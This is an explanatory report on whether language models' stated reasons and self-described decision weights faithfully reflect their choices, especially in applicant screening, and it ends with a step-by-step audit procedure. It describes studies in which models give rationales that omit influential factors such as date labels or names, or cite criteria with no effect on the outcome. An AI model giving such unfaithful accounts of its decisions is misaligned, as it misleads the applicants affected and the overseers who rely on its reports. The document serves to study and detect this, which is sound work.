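The figures in the first row are close to zero, so the trained models weren't relying on common sense. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the fitted weights. Estimation error explains some of the rest, because each set of five weights came from 50 choices.

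For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The last two rows cover 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had no special training on these characters and inferred preferences for them. These cases are closer to ordinary applicant screening, where the employer writes a prompt and the model supplies its own weights.

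These results are also harder to interpret because the weights were no longer random, so common sense could have contributed to both the choices and the reports. Training on accurate reports might also have taught the models to use the scale better, for example by giving negative weights more readily. Having a second model guess the weights, as in the comparison with human observers, would show how much of the 0.71 reflects knowledge of the model's own decisions.

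*Worth the Weight*, a preprint, compares models with 436 people. The models and the people chose between homes that differed on six attributes, then reported in two formats how much weight they had given each attribute. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs. Three newer models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were at least as accurate as people. This is encouraging for employers who use recent models, but preferences about homes are fairly predictable, so a model with conventional preferences could describe them accurately without using any information specific to itself.

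Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau found some support for this explanation in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). They tested open Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters before training them on any invented preferences. All but the smallest reported their weights more accurately than chance, and larger models did better. The researchers suggest that the models used common sense both to make their choices and to describe them.

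### Introspection or stored self-description

An accurate report doesn't show whether the model examined the process behind its decisions or learned a description of itself during training, along with the behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test which happened.

Atkinson and colleagues count a report as introspection if it is accurate and the process it describes helped to cause it. They repeated the training with random weights and measured the largest Qwen3 model at two stages. At the earlier stage, the model followed the new policy but could not yet describe it well. The correlation was 0.82 between its fitted and intended weights, but only 0.25 between its reported and fitted weights. At the later stage, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

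The researchers then built 32 pairs of models on these two versions. Both models in a pair made similar choices for the same new character, but only one reported its weights accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to a model's choices and to its reports. The two sets of estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that the accurate models used some of the same information for both tasks.

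Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard. They require the report to depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, and the model to represent those states as its own. They illustrate the second requirement with a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activity passes a threshold. The program could report reliably without monitoring itself in their sense.

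Singh and colleagues' own experiments concern two other tests of introspection. In one, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity, but simple classifiers given only the input did just as well. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their internal activity, and they often mistook an unusual prompt for tampering. Singh and colleagues accept that random weights are a strong safeguard against guessing, but note that the reports could still come from stored self-knowledge.

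The two groups partly disagree about what the word should mean. Evidence that choices and reports share a cause supports Atkinson and colleagues' claim but would not meet Singh and colleagues' second requirement.

An employer can check whether a report is accurate by comparing it with the model's decisions, without knowing the mechanism that produced it. The mechanism matters more when the policy changes. If a model relies on a stored description, fine-tuning it on the employer's past hiring decisions may leave that description out of date. The earlier version of the Qwen3 model had this fault, since it followed its new weights fairly closely but described them badly. An employer should repeat the comparison after every round of training.

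### Reasons written for a single decision

Accurate numbers don't guarantee accurate rationales, because a criterion can carry weight overall without having been decisive for the applicant in question.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) comes closest to comparing cited criteria with fitted weights. Twelve models acted as travel assistants, and each recommended one of five invented hotels and gave a short reason. The researchers randomised seven attributes and the order in which the hotels were listed, and collected 3,024 choices per model in the main experiment.

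| Change to a hotel | Effect on its chance of recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Top guest rating | +31.6 |
| High price | −30.0 |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 |
| More reviews | +8.3 |
| Belongs to a chain | −1.8 |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 |

In a study of language models choosing hotels, the rank correlation between how prominent an attribute was in the models' reasons and its effect on their choices ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. The models cited the hotel's brand more often than its small effect justified, and they acted on the number of reviews and list position without naming them. Being first in the list had about the same effect on average as a $12 cut in the nightly price, and roughly ten times that effect for one model.

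These correlations are weaker evidence of a match than they appear. With only eight factors to rank, a correlation of 0.59 would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The chosen options also tend to have the most heavily weighted attributes, so a model could achieve a high correlation just by listing the strengths of whatever it chose.

In the 16-profile example, an explainer that doesn't know the scoring rule could still cite attributes at rates that correlate perfectly with the fitted weights. Among the eight accepted applicants, 75% have experience, 75% have software skill, 75% have a certificate and 50% have an unbroken work history. An explainer that listed every strength of every accepted applicant would cite the attributes at these rates. The fitted weights are 50, 50, 50 and 0 percentage points, so the correlation between citation rates and weights would be 1. This is another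 reason to compare the model's rationales with those of a second model that sees only the profile and the outcome.

The factors the hotel models failed to mention are stronger evidence, and a study of language models judging which of two answers is better found larger omissions. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added false labels to the answers, such as dates of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels. Six models judged 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts, and gave a short reason each time.

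Most of the models preferred the answer with the newer date. On creative texts, swapping the dates changed the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer by 71 percentage points, but its stated reasons never mentioned the date. The same swap changed GPT-4o's rate by 30 points on factual explanations and 16 on creative texts, and its reasons never mentioned the date either. Labels attributing an answer to a human, an expert or a language model also affected the choices, but the models' reasons almost never acknowledged them.

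Two open models behaved differently on the factual explanations. Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons, and its choices shifted by 37 points. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 57%, and its choices shifted by 32 points. If a judge mentioned the date only when it had determined the choice, the mention rate would about equal the shift, so both models mentioned the date at least as often as its effect required. On creative texts, their choices shifted by 31 and 29 points, but they mentioned the date in 0% and 5% of reasons.

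A model may disclose an influence when it screens applicants for one job but not for another, so an employer would need to test the rationales separately for, say, accountants and designers. All six models are now old, and newer ones may disclose more.

A model can also identify a relevant fact and not use it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one of which had been right more often in the past. They asked in separate conversations which source had the better record and which report to accept. They swapped the sources' records and measured how much the choices changed. The table gives results for six of the models.

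| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Change in choices after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but reliability had no effect on one model's choices and completely determined another's. Some responded to other features instead. Qwen3.5-27B identified the more reliable source 99.2% of the time, yet swapping the records changed its choices by only 0.7 points, while changing the order of the reports changed them by 43.7.

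Zhang and colleagues' results show how an unsound rationale could arise. To write "the applicant has no certificate", a screening model only has to detect that the certificate is missing, and the models in this study often recognized facts that had no effect on their choices. The study measured recognition with direct questions, so it doesn't show how often a written reason would cite an unused fact. Unlike most of the evidence on rationales, it includes models from 2026.

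Instructions changed how much some models used information they had recognised. Adding an explicit principle for weighing the evidence increased the effect of the sources' records by 39 and 47 points in two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, compared with a structured list of the same facts. A smaller Qwen model showed no comparable increase.

### What exists for hiring

No published study seems to have compared cited criteria with fitted weights in hiring, but several cover part of the comparison.

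Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether hiring models' stated reasons leave out factors that influence their decisions. They used 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions from earlier work by Karvonen and Marks. A language model suggested factors that might matter, such as gender or fluency in Spanish, and edited each résumé to make the factor more or less prominent. Seven models then decided whether to interview each version of the candidate.

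The method flags a factor if the edits change decisions more often in one direction than the other and the model cites the factor in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. The flagged effects in hiring were about 3 to 5 percentage points. Several models favoured women or candidates with names associated with Black Americans without giving this as a reason. QwQ-32B's interview rate was 4 percentage points higher when candidates had stronger Spanish, but it seldom cited this. The method did not flag Spanish for the other six models because they cited it.

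Some of these findings are fragile. About a third of the flagged effects across hiring, loans and university admissions had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The results also depended on how the edit signalled the factor. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 left gender out of its reasoning for some versions of the edit but cited it for another. However, the researchers may have missed some hidden influences, because they counted a factor as cited even when the model dismissed it as irrelevant.

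The method is designed to find incomplete reasons, but it doesn't test whether the criteria a model cites affect its decisions. A model could therefore pass even if it told every rejected applicant that they lacked experience and experience had no influence on the outcome.

*Can AI Judge You?* reports that the reasons its models gave often diverged from their decisions, and that attempts to manipulate the screening could make the reasons inconsistent even when the decision stayed the same. But its test of fidelity doesn't compare the reasons with the weights it estimates.

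Hoffmann and colleagues may already have most of what the missing comparison needs, because their prompt asked Gemini to explain each score. If they kept the explanations, they could code the criteria cited in a random sample of a few thousand and compare them with the weights they have already fitted. The comparison would cover scores instead of accept/reject decisions, and only one older model, but it would need no further calls to that model.

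## Finding out why a cited criterion carries no weight

Suppose a model's rationales cite too little experience for 40% of the applicants it rejects, but an equivalence test confirms that experience has negligible weight in the regression. Unfaithful rationales could explain this mismatch, but so could at least five other problems, several of which are mistakes in the experiment.

The same ambiguity arises in studies of people. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, note that stated and fitted weights can disagree because the judge lacks insight, the judge is inconsistent, or the researcher's measure of an attribute differs from what the judge means by it. They analysed a public data set in which 1,396 people rated how much they valued seven qualities in a chatbot's answers, such as factual accuracy and safety, and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models.

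At first, the priorities seemed almost unrelated to the scores. When someone's relative priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, the weight of that quality in their scores was only 0.08 points higher on a 100-point scale. But the researchers had measured the qualities with simple features of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for factual accuracy. When they instead used other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer, the difference in weight was 0.93 points. Averaging many opinions also reduces noise, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, a researcher with only the first measure could easily have attributed the weak relationship to the participants' lack of insight.

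### Levels and combinations

The simplest explanation for a missing weight is that the attribute's levels are too close together. Suppose the points rule from the 16-profile example gives 0.6 points for each year of experience, up to a maximum of 3. Software skill and a certificate still earn 2 points each, and the pass mark is still 4. If the pool contains only applicants with one or two years of experience, the second year never changes who passes, so experience has a weight of zero. If the levels are one and five years, its weight is 50 percentage points. In both pools, "too little experience" is a true reason for rejecting an applicant with software skill, no certificate and one year of experience, because the same applicant would have passed with four years.

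To check for this, the experimenter can add a much higher level and run the pool again. The right level depends on the model. In *Can AI Judge You?*, the score cutoff that best matched a model's decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100 across models, so raising a score from 55 to 65 could reverse one model's decision and leave another's unchanged.

Asking the model to choose between two applicants can reveal effects too small to show in its accept/reject decisions. In the résumé pairs from *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, the candidates differed by only one to three relevant qualifications, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified one 96% of the time. If a model reliably prefers the more experienced of two otherwise identical applicants, it can use the difference in experience. The experimenter should present each pair in both orders. A model may also weigh attributes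 differently when it compares applicants than when it judges them one at a time.

Experience may also matter only in combination with other attributes. The interaction tests described earlier will find most of these cases, but they can miss an effect confined to a small group. Suppose experience reverses the decision only for applicants who have a licence, a degree, a certificate, software skill and no career break. If each of those five attributes has two levels, this group is one thirty-second of the pool, so experience has a weight of about 3 percentage points. The experimenter would call that negligible because it is below the 5-point bound suggested earlier. Yet if the model rejects members of this group and cites too little experience, the cited reason is correct. To find such groups, the experimenter can list the matched pairs in which experience reverses the decision and see what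 those applicants have in common.

### Inferring experience from an asking price

A model can also cite a quality that it infers from a different attribute. In an invented case, a company offers €400 a day for a freelance accountant. The eight applicants cover every combination of asking rate (€250 or €400), experience (five or nine years), and having or lacking a certificate. The model accepts the four who ask for €400. It rejects the four who ask for €250 and tells each of them that their experience seems limited. The asking rate has a weight of 100 percentage points and experience has none, so all four reasons count as unsound.

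Inexperience could still have played a part in the rejections. The model may treat a low rate as a sign that an accountant has handled only simple work, even over many years. The rationale would then include the model's conclusion but omit the low rate that led to it. That would still be a bad explanation to give applicants, who might work for years to gain experience when they only needed to ask for a higher rate. Alternatively, the model may penalise low rates for another reason, such as the risk that the accountant will soon leave for better-paid work, and cite inexperience because it is a conventional reason for rejection.

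These two possibilities predict different results if the experimenter adds text to the four low-rate applications.

| Text added | Accepted if the model infers inexperience from the rate | Accepted if it penalises the rate for another reason |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant sentence | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| An account of difficult audits the applicant has led | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Real results would be less clear-cut because the account might improve an applicant's chances whatever the asking rate. The experimenter should therefore also add it to some rejected applicants who ask for €400, which means adding weaker candidates to the pool. If it helps both groups equally, the experimenter learns nothing about the rate. A sentence explaining the low rate, such as one mentioning a discount for local clients, would be a less specific test because it could also dispel other doubts about the applicant.

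Language models make inferences of this kind. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, varied the prices of 40 grocery products and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to fill in details that the prompt left out. When the price was higher, the model also gave higher values for the price the customer last paid, the price of a competing product and the number of days before the product expired. In a simulated shopping task, the model's purchases rose and then fell as the price increased, whereas about 1,000 people who took a similar survey bought less at higher prices.

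Stating the missing facts in the prompt holds them constant, but Gui and Toubia warn that it also makes them unusually prominent. For example, a shopper might never think about a competing product that the prompt mentions. Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model how the experiment varies the price, which improved the simulations for every model they tested.

A real screening prompt wouldn't include a note explaining that the rates are random, so the experimenter should not use decisions made with the note to estimate the weights. The note could still help with diagnosis, because if the penalty for a low rate disappears when it is added, the model was probably treating the rate as a sign of something else. But the note might also lead the model to ignore rates, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the test with added experience.

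Gemini's penalty for low rates in the freelancer experiment may be a real example. Hoffmann and colleagues note that a low rate could instead reflect a pricing strategy or an urgent need for money, so penalising it might exclude good candidates. The weights would not have exposed the problem here, because experience had the largest weight of any attribute. A rationale citing experience would pass the weight score even if it were given to a freelancer with nine years of experience whose only shortcoming was the rate. The decisiveness score would be more likely to detect the mistake.

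### Unstable decisions and miscoded reasons

Random variation between runs shrinks the weights, as in the earlier comparison of two models. If a model departs from its usual decision in a share q of runs, regardless of the applicant, then

measured effect = true effect × (1 − 2q)

A true effect of 50 percentage points falls to 10 when q is 0.4. More runs make the estimate more precise, but it still centers on 10 rather than 50. The experimenter can instead run each profile many times, take the majority decision for each, and fit the weights to those decisions.

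An estimate can also be too imprecise to compare with anything. In the chatbot data, Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, and the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations produced similarly low correlations even when people had stable differences in their weights, because the typical participant had only six conversations.

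Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, showed how to separate inconsistency from other causes. (Hoffman was a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute and is not the Hoffmann of the freelancer experiment.) Two judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then did so again several days later. Hoffman corrected the fit of each judge's additive equation for inconsistency:

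corrected R = R / √reliability

R is the correlation between the equation's predictions and the judge's estimates, and reliability is the correlation between the judge's two sets of estimates. For the first judge, R was 0.948 and reliability was 0.876. Correcting R for unreliability gave a figure slightly above 1, so the judge's inconsistency could explain everything the equation missed. For the second judge, the corrected R was 0.907, which left about 18% of the variation unexplained.

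Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the nine pieces of information according to their importance. The second judge's points closely matched the fitted weights, but the first judge's did not, with the largest differences on three of the nine. The equation had captured the first judge's policy almost perfectly, so inconsistency or the wrong kind of equation is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

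Errors in coding the model's stated reasons can create a mismatch between those reasons and the regression weights, even when the decisions are stable. If "no experience with our accounting software" is coded as a complaint about experience, a model that weighs only software skill will seem to cite a criterion it doesn't use. Chen and colleagues used text-matching rules to find comments in which participants asked for shorter or longer answers. About three-quarters of the comments the rules flagged were real requests, but the rules found only about a fifth of all the requests. In a screening study, false matches would make the model's reasons look unsound, and missed mentions would make them look incomplete.

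A second coder should reread a sample of the rationales, some coded as citing the criterion and some coded as not citing it, without seeing the first coder's classifications. Checking only the suspicious citations would correct errors that count against the model and leave other errors uncorrected.

### Hoffman's objection

If none of these problems explains the mismatch, an unfaithful rationale becomes the most likely cause. But the evidence for that still depends on a regression, and Hoffman argued that even a regression with perfect predictions doesn't reveal how the judge reached the decisions. He gave the example of a judge whose estimates follow either of these formulas:

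J = X + Y

J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

One calculation adds the attributes X and Y, while the other squares them, multiplies them and takes a root. The two always give the same answer when X and Y are positive, so no set of judgments could show which one the judge performed.

Hoffman borrowed the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy to describe this. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. Similarly, a fitted equation accurately describes some properties of a judge and leaves out others. Hoffman didn't think this was a serious drawback, because he expected the equations to predict later test results and didn't require them to resemble anything inside the judge.

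Hoffman applied the argument to a judge's own explanation in one of his examples. A psychologist estimated people's sociability from eight personality scores. In a detailed account of his method, he said he paid most attention to extreme scores and considered some scores in pairs. An equation based on this description had a correlation of 0.88 with his judgments, compared with 0.91 for an ordinary weighted sum. Hoffman suggested that the psychologist might like to think of himself "as being more complex than he actually is", though he warned against generalising from one person. By Hoffman's own argument, the psychologist may still have combined the scores as he described, because the result shows only that his description predicted his judgments no better than a weighted sum did.

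This is a strong objection to any claim that a language model adds up points, but a much weaker defence of a mistaken rationale. An applicant who reads "too little experience" wants to know whether more experience would have changed the decision, and two formulas that agree on every profile must imply the same answer. If the formulas disagree about some profiles, the experimenter can write applications with those profiles and see which formula predicts the model's decisions.

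Changing an attribute is a direct test of whether the decision depends on it. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines influence this way, removing one piece of information at a time, sampling the model's answer several times and checking whether it changes. The paper distinguishes this dependence from the model's internal reliance on the information. A fact that supports an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence. In hiring, experience would likewise count as having no influence for an applicant who falls short on everything else, even if the model took it into account.

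Some rationales do make claims about the process. "The low rate suggests limited experience" describes an intermediate conclusion, and the test with added evidence can support that claim only indirectly. Examining the model's internal activity doesn't easily settle such claims either. *What Would Falsify It?* planted a statement in which an authority endorsed a wrong answer, confirmed that the statement affected the model's decisions, and then used three methods to look for signs that the model's explanations drew on it. The paper does not treat an absence of such signs as proof that the explanations didn't draw on the statement, because each method altered only one position or component at a time and would miss an influence that appears only when several are changed together.

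### Supplying the fact that was missing

Rastogi's experiment supplied the fact that a model had cited as missing, then had the model choose again. This tests a stated reason directly and doesn't need a regression.

In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to choose which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. The sentence was false, but the test only required it to supply the missing information. An irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season did not change the choice. Neither sentence had any effect when Rastogi added it to the profile of a third film that the model hadn't mentioned.

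These four edits separate the effect of what a sentence says from the effect of where it appears. Rastogi also repeated every question without any edit, and the answer stayed the same all 1,264 times. In the three parts of the largest run, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose among four options, three other models did the same, and the first three then chose among six.

In the table, "25 to 7" means that in 25 cases only the first edit switched the choice to the edited option, and in 7 cases only the second did. The odds ratio, in brackets, is one number divided by the other. An asterisk marks a result that remained significant after correction for all 12 comparisons.

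| Comparison | First three models, four options | Other three models, four options | First three models, six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, added to the rejected option | 25 to 7 (3.57)* | 10 to 6 (1.67) | 32 to 15 (2.13) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, added to an unmentioned option | 17 to 6 (2.83) | 13 to 4 (3.25) | 22 to 5 (4.40)* |
| Missing fact, added to the rejected or the unmentioned option | 34 to 18 (1.89) | 15 to 18 (0.83) | 51 to 25 (2.04)* |
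| Irrelevant sentence, added to the rejected or the unmentioned option | 19 to 9 (2.11) | 11 to 9 (1.22) | 36 to 9 (4.00)* |

The odds ratio of 3.57 is the best evidence that the stated reasons were related to the choices, and it remained significant whichever of the three models Rastogi left out. But the effect was smaller than that ratio suggests. The two edits had different results in only 32 of about 380 cases, so in more than nine in ten, supplying the missing fact had the same result as adding an irrelevant sentence.

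The result also failed to replicate with the other three models. They produced so few switches that Rastogi couldn't tell whether the effect was absent or just hard to detect. All three were versions of Qwen or built on it, so the sample was not very varied.

The missing fact often helped an unmentioned option too, although this result was significant only with six options and depended on one model. If the effect is real, the fact may have made any option more attractive, in which case its absence would not explain why the model rejected a particular one. Similarly, in hiring, experience might improve every applicant's chances, including applicants the model had rejected for a different reason.

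The strongest result was the effect of location alone with six options (p = 0.0008), which was unrelated to the stated reason. When a model names an option it ruled out, it may tend to name its second choice, and a small disturbance could move that option into first place. Before any edit, the rejected options had about twice the probability of the unmentioned ones. When Rastogi compared options with more similar starting probabilities, the difference persisted in one part of the run, but there were too few cases to be conclusive. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, some of these switches would have looked like evidence that the reasons were true.

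The program that extracted the models' choices misread 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check, and the film example also shows how this happened. One response began with the chosen film and then ruled out the other, and the program recorded the rejected film as the choice.

The options were encyclopedia entries rather than job applicants, and the missing facts were mostly dates, parents and film directors. Most of the questions had a correct answer that the added fact shouldn't have changed. The film question, for instance, wasn't about *The Hole in the Wall*. Experience is a legitimate reason to prefer an applicant, so if a screening model's reasons are true, supplying it should have a larger effect. Rastogi also cautions that the second answer is a new decision, and concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the first decision.

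When a screening model judges one applicant at a time, there is no third option to edit. The experimenter can instead use another rejected applicant who has the same shortcoming but whom the model gave a different reason for rejecting. Both applicants should have similar acceptance rates over repeated runs, so that neither is much closer to the pass mark than the other.

### An order of checks

Before investigating a mismatch, an auditor should decide which checks to run and what result would count in each. Otherwise the auditor can keep searching until they find an excuse for the model. The checks that take the least work come first.

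1. Reread the rationales. A second coder classifies a mixed sample without seeing the first coder's answers, and the auditor compares the recorded decisions with the model's actual replies. If many of the citations turn out to be errors, the auditor corrects the coding and recalculates the scores.
2. Repeat the calls. If the same application often gets different decisions, the auditor fits the weights to the majority decisions. If there is no clear majority for most applicants, the decisions are too unstable for a useful test of the reasons.
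3. Ask what the application contains. In a separate call, the model reports the applicant's experience. If it gets this wrong, the auditor makes the text clearer and runs the pool again.
4. Look through the matched pairs. A few reversals concentrated in one group suggest an interaction, and the auditor should score that group's rationales separately.
5. Widen the levels. The auditor adds the highest and lowest plausible values to the pool, and checks that the other attributes leave enough borderline applicants for a difference to show.
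6. Look for an inference. The auditor compares rejected applicants who received the reason with those who received another one. If those told they lack experience mostly have low asking rates, the next step is to add direct evidence of experience and see whether the penalty for a low rate shrinks.
7. Supply what the rationale says is missing. This test needs new applicants who played no part in the earlier checks, with an irrelevant edit and a comparison applicant as controls. If the acceptance rate rises no more than it does after the irrelevant edit, and the confidence interval rules out a meaningful difference, the auditor can call the reason unsound for applicants of that kind.
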